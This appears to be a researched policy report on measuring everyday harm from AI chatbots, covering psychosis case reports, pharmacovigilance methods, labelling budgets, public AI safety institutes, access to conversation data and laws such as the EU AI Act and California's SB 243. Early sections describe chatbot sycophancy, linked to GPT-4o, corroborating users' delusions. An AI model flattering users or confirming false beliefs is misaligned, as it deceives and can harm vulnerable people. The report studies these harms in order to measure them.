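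Most of these cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the Vanderbilt researchers connect them with that model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence for this connection, because the search covered about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it, and chatbots became much more popular over that period. Most of the cases would probably have come after the release even if GPT-4o had been no worse than earlier models.

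Records alone can't easily show whether chatbot use worsens psychosis or psychosis leads to heavy chatbot use. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and spend the night talking to a chatbot. Other causes are often present too. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

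To separate these explanations, researchers need to know when the symptoms and the chatbot use began, and to compare users with similar patients who don't use chatbots. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment histories, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The logs could show whether a delusion was present in a patient's first messages or developed later. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a project that will measure how often psychiatric records mention chatbots and review patients with psychosis for a possible link to chatbot use.

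Nobody appears to have published a similar search for physical harm, such as wrong doses or delayed treatment. In *Patient use of AI chatbots*, Hutnyan (2026) wrote in September that we still know "next to nothing" about patients who use chatbots for their own care.

### How drug regulators handle the same problem

Regulators have tracked the side effects of medicines for decades with reports that are just as incomplete. Doctors and patients report suspected cases, and regulators investigate unusual patterns. Researchers then test whether the medicine is responsible with a study that also counts how many people took it.

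In 1999, US health officials had 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in babies given a new rotavirus vaccine. Some babies develop this blockage without a vaccine, so the reports proved little by themselves. Officials suspended use of the vaccine, and studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated babies later put the extra risk at roughly one in 10,000.

Regulators often find signals of possible harm by comparing reports about one product with reports about others. Suppose 4% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is 4, and a ratio above 2 is a common reason to look more closely. A similar comparison might work for chatbots. In their Reddit study, Li and colleagues found that complaints about GPT models were more often about safety and fairness, while those about Gemini were more often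 about privacy. Such differences could come from the products or from who uses them, so they justify investigation but don't show which chatbot is more dangerous.

The second stage is harder for chatbots than for drugs. Prescription records show who received a drug and when, but only the chatbot's provider knows who received a particular answer. A chatbot may also change several times before a study is finished, while a drug stays the same for years.

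Chance partly decides who gets a bad answer from a chatbot, which helps researchers measure harm. Suppose 10,000 people describe a sore, swollen calf in much the same words, and the model fails to mention a possible blood clot to 500 of them. If they let researchers link their chats to their hospital records, the researchers could compare what share of each group later needed emergency treatment. The comparison would be fair only if the questions were alike. People who mention a recent flight are more likely to get a warning and also more likely to have a clot, which could make the warning look harmful.

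No such system appears to exist for AI yet. An October 2025 article in Psychiatric Times reported no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* summarises a workshop whose participants called for more standardised measurement and closer coordination between companies, researchers and regulators. The OECD has built part of the reporting stage and is developing a form for people to submit incidents directly. It also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. The UCSF and London projects are early attempts at the testing stage, but they cover only psychiatric patients.

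To help test a signal, a report would need to include the date, the model and, with the user's permission, the conversation.

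## Staff, money and access to data

For many outside teams, access to data is a bigger obstacle than money, because labelling enough answers to measure a common harm costs less than one engineer's annual salary. A university or a regulator can hire good doctors and statisticians and still have no representative conversations for them to study.

### Who does the work

| Staff | What they do |
| --- | --- |
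| Subject experts, such as doctors or journalists | Define the harm and label answers |
| Survey statisticians | Design the sample and calculate the rate and its margin of error |
| Social scientists | Run trials and follow-up interviews to learn what people believed and did |
| Privacy and data engineers | Draw conversations from the logs, remove identifying details and run the judge |
| Trained graders | Make simpler judgements, such as whether a conversation concerns health |
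| Speakers of many languages | Grade answers in the language the user wrote in |

Large projects have relied on dozens or hundreds of subject experts.

| Project | Experts | Their work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | Helped write grading criteria for 5,000 conversations |
| NOHARM | 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists | Made 12,747 ratings of possible medical actions |
| OpenAI's October 2025 update on sensitive conversations | More than 170 mental-health experts | Advised on how ChatGPT should respond, and reviewed more than 1,800 answers |
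| The EBU's news audit | Journalists from 22 broadcasters | Graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages |

These headcounts are a poor measure of the work each person did. The NOHARM physicians averaged about 440 ratings each, while some of the experts OpenAI consulted may have given only a few hours of advice.

Wu and colleagues used their physicians' time efficiently by scoring 45 language models and four clinical tools against the same ratings. They needed only another 1,410 labels, from three physicians, to check their LLM judge. A team that samples everyday use can't reuse its ratings this way, because every new sample contains new questions and answers.

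A security evaluation team needs different staff, who can break into a computer network, judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, or build the software that lets a model act as an agent. The UK's AI Security Institute has leaders from the intelligence agency GCHQ, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its advisory board members come from national security and machine learning. In August 2026 it was recruiting for a team on cyberattacks and autonomous systems, according to its job listing *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

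Teams that measure everyday harm need engineers and statisticians, as security evaluation teams do. But they also need experts in fields such as medicine, because a specialist in software vulnerabilities can't tell whether a dose of warfarin is safe. A government that wants to measure everyday harm would therefore mostly have to hire new people instead of reassigning its security evaluators.

### A worked budget

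Suppose a team expects about 5% of health answers to be harmful and wants to estimate the rate with a margin of error of one percentage point. It needs to check 1,825 answers. If three doctors each spend five minutes on every answer and the majority decides, the 5,475 reviews take about 456 hours. At $150 an hour, that costs about $68,000.

The team can save a quarter of this cost without changing any labels. When the first two doctors agree, the third can't change the majority, so the third needs to read only the answers they disagree on. If the first two disagree 22.5% of the time, as physicians did in HealthBench, the cost falls to about $51,000.

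A cheap judge saves more money. Suppose a judge labels 50,000 answers at two cents each, for a total of $1,000. If it is as accurate as the judge in the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, which flagged 6% of answers when about 5% were harmful, doctors need to label only about 880 answers to reach the same margin of error.

| Method | Answers doctors read | Doctors' hours | Total cost |
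| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three doctors read every answer | 1,825 | 456 | $68,000 |
| The third doctor only breaks ties | 1,825 | 338 | $51,000 |
| A judge, and three doctors for each answer they read | 880 | 220 | $34,000 |
| A judge, and the third doctor only breaks ties | 880 | 163 | $25,000 |

Rare harms cost far more to measure. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, three doctors would each have to read the same 96,000 answers, which would take 24,000 hours in total and cost $3.6 million. Having a judge sort the answers by risk would reduce the cost but make the estimate less precise. In the earlier example with a million answers, doctors read 7,300, which would cost about $274,000. The true rate could still have been about twice the estimate.

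Measuring separate rates for different groups also raises the cost. A team that wanted the original 5% estimate for each of ten languages would need ten samples of 1,825 answers, which would cost about $680,000 without a judge. The team would also have to find doctors who speak each language.

The permanent staff would probably cost more than the labels for any common harm. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimates that a technical employee costs the US government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Six would cost $2.1 million a year, though they could measure many harms in that time. In IFP's budget for a security evaluator, computing adds 8% to the cost of staff and overheads, and outside contracts and grants add 10%. A team measuring everyday harm would probably spend less on computing and much more on outside doctors.

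### What public institutes spend

The AI Security Institute is one of the largest public bodies that test AI models. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October but did not specify how many years the money would cover.

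The AI Security Institute's priorities are mostly about security. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, explained the new name in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other government programmes covered. He didn't mention wrong health advice. In its review of 2025, the institute highlighted cyber, biology, chemistry and software engineering. It also studies how AI influences people's views, which overlaps with research on how chatbots mislead their users.

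The American equivalent is much smaller. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. IFP's estimate is about $15 million because it includes part of a loan.

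The White House requested $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, partly to test new models quickly and to evaluate Chinese ones. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told FedScoop that CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. IFP's estimate is $84 million.

The US would have to spend about $350 million a year, more than 20 times CAISI's funding, to match the share of its budget that the UK spends on its institute. The UK government spends about £1.3 trillion a year, so the institute's £66 million is about 0.005% of it, and $350 million is about the same share of a $7 trillion US federal budget. IFP's estimate of $850 million a year looks too high.

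By October 2026 the American centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office was informally receiving reports from CAISSI officials, which raised concerns about the officials' independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny and without a permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. An institute that doesn't publish could still warn the government about a harmful chatbot, but it couldn't inform the public or let other researchers check its methods.

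The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists. Its main job is to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so only some of its staff evaluate models.

In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, also launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that comes closer to measuring everyday harm. ARIA combines red-teaming of each application with model testing, which checks whether the application does what its makers claim, and field testing, which examines what happens when people use it normally.

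ARIA's pilot used three tasks: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals for people with dietary needs, and giving travel information. A red team might eventually trick the meal planner into recommending peanuts to someone with an allergy, while a field test could show how often this happens to people who mention their allergy once and then ask for a week of dinners. But because NIST chose the tasks, even a perfect field test would measure harm only in those tasks, not across everything people ask a general-purpose model.

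### Security risks or everyday harms

Supporters of assigning scarce evaluators to security have a strong argument about scale, since a wrong answer about a sore calf can kill one person, while a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could kill millions. Governments also have classified information and secure laboratories that universities lack. IFP argues that the US government was largely unprepared when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 greatly improved AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, despite more than a year of warnings.

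Supporters of more work on everyday harm reply that such harm is already happening, and to far more people. In a House of Commons debate in May 2026, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. The example is imperfect because people asked Grok for many of those images, which makes it misuse. But it shows that testing a model before release may reveal little about how often the model will cause harm afterwards.

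Comparing the expected tolls of the two kinds of harm doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends heavily on the probabilities assumed. If chatbots injured one in a million of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users each week, there would be 300 injuries a week, or about 15,600 a year. A one in 1,000 annual chance of an AI-assisted attack that injures 15.6 million people would have the same expected toll. The injury rate and the attack figures are invented, and a tenfold change in either probability would make one toll ten times the other. Researchers could measure the everyday rate by sampling, but they can't use that method to find the probability of an attack that hasn't happened.

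Public opinion doesn't clearly favour either side. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) asked 1,000 Americans to choose repeatedly between two statements about making AI safe. The top statement, out of 136, was a warning about overreliance on technology that people don't understand. Two statements about checking for harm after release came 22nd and 33rd. But misuse ranked highest on average among the categories of risk, and participants cared more about good oversight than about any single risk. The survey is more than three years old, and far more people now use chatbots.

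A stronger argument for measuring everyday harm is that it costs little compared with security work. One percent of the AI Security Institute's annual budget is £660,000. At $1.30 to the pound, that would pay doctors to review the answers in about a dozen studies of 1,825 answers each, even without an automated judge. A government could therefore fund a small programme without seriously weakening its security work.

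Companies should probably pay for most of this work, since they profit from the products and already have the logs. But a company has an interest in finding a low rate of harm, so someone independent still needs to check the sample, the definition and the labels.

### Who can see the conversations

The AI Security Institute tests some leading models before release, and signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have agreed to let outside evaluators test their riskiest models. But even extensive testing doesn't give evaluators access to users' conversations, so they can't tell from it what the public would ask a model.

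| Source of conversations | Who can use it | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A provider's logs | Its staff and contractors | Privacy law, the provider's own policy and users' settings |
| A partnership with a provider | Researchers the provider chooses | The provider usually limits what they can see or publish |
| The EU's Digital Services Act | Researchers whom a national regulator approves | Only designated services, and only research on systemic risks in the EU |
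| Volunteers' exported chats | Any team that recruits them | Informed consent, and usually approval from an ethics committee |
| Public collections such as WildChat | Anyone who accepts the licence | Old conversations from people who agreed to share them |
| Court orders and official investigations | Lawyers and regulators | Confidentiality, and use only for that case |

Volunteers are often the most practical source of data for an outside team. People in the EU have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, and ChatGPT lets users download their history. A researcher can ask volunteers to donate these files and then interview them about what they did after the conversations, which a provider can't learn from its logs. EU law treats health information as especially sensitive, so researchers normally need explicit consent or another specific legal basis to use it. Conversations can also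 contain details about relatives and friends who never agreed to take part.

Providers can draw large samples of conversations for outsiders. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. If one conversation in 10,000 caused a certain harm, a random sample of that size would contain about 2,000 examples. But the publishers' lawyers wanted the conversations as evidence for the copyright case, and they can't simply pass them to health researchers.

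Regulators can also demand information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children from chatbots that act as companions. A regulator can use such orders to obtain unpublished internal estimates, though it may keep commercially sensitive answers confidential.

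A provider could also let outsiders measure a rate without showing them any conversations. The researchers would send it a definition of the harm, instructions for a judge and a rule for drawing the sample. The provider would run the judge on its own computers, have doctors under a confidentiality agreement label some of the answers, and return only the counts. This protects users' privacy fairly well, but the researchers would have to trust the provider to follow the sampling rule, or send an auditor to check that it had.

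### What the law requires

By December 2026 several laws required AI companies to look for or report some kinds of harm. None of the main ones required a company to publish how often its chatbot misleads people or gives them dangerous health advice.

| Law | What it requires | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents | A rate of harm in ordinary use |
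| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines must assess systemic risks every year and publish reports | A standard measure of harm, and services the Commission hasn't designated |
| California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243 | Operators must publish their protocol for suicidal users and, from July 2027, report how many crisis referrals they made | How many users were at risk, and how many received a bad answer |
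| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Large developers must publish their plans for catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents | Most everyday harm |

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to someone's health, so a death caused by a chatbot's answer about a blood clot could qualify. Under the code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, a developer has 10 days to report a death after learning that its model may have been involved, and 15 days to report serious harm to health. But developers can report only the cases they hear about, and the person with the swollen calf or their family may never connect the clot with the chatbot. Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often models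 harm people, because it would not include how many times people used them.

The code also shows how much the EU's rules emphasise security. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation concerns deliberate or strategic influence on a large scale, so it covers some ways of misleading people but not mistakes about medicine. Signatories must also consider other possible risks, including those to public health, so a developer could choose to measure dangerous health advice under the code.

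The Digital Services Act covers everyday harm more directly. It applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Designated services must assess their effects on public health and on people's physical and mental wellbeing, and pay for an independent audit. Google Search, where AI Overviews appear, was designated in 2023. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, but the duties begin only four months after designation. Even a designated company chooses its own methods, so it could describe its safeguards at length without estimating how often they fail.

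The same act lets approved researchers request internal data from designated services, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security. This is a promising way to measure harm from AI answers in search, but it doesn't cover chatbots that the Commission hasn't designated.

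California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could include some general-purpose chatbots. Companies must report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but these counts will be hard to interpret without a denominator. A company that failed to detect any suicidal users would report zero referrals.

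### The case for regular transparency reports

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that companies running chatbots should publish regular reports on harmful output, as social media companies do for harmful posts. For each kind of harm, a company would explain how it defines and detects the harm, how often it occurred during the reporting period, and how well the company's safeguards work. The report would also describe how the company enforced its rules when users broke them.

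Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a company needs to analyse only a small sample of conversations to measure how often its model harms people. Software could find the conversations about medicine, law or money, and experts could then decide which answers were wrong. Their proposal covers only companies that run models as a service, because developers can't see the conversations when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

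Companies are likely to object to the cost of hiring experts and covering many languages, to the legal and reputational risk of publishing bad results, and to revealing how people use their products. The cost objection is weak for common harms, because a study of 1,825 answers costs tens of thousands of dollars. The legal risk is more serious. If a company published an honest estimate of 50,000 dangerous answers a month, plaintiffs could quote it in lawsuits, while a competitor that had never measured would have nothing to disclose. A voluntary system therefore puts the companies that measure most carefully at a disadvantage, which a legal requirement for every large provider would reduce.

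OpenAI has published some of what such a report would contain, including estimates of how many users show signs of crisis, but it has not published how often its models respond badly to those users. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended in 2023 that companies monitor the effects of their models after release and share data on how people use them. OpenAI responded that it was committed to understanding those effects and sharing what it learned, and agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation.

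A reporting law would also have to define harm. If each company wrote its own definition, a company that counted only answers leading to a confirmed death would appear far safer than one that counted every answer with potential for severe harm. Regulators could set a few common definitions, have the same independent doctors label a random sample of answers from each company, and require companies to report an absolute rate with its denominator and margin of error.
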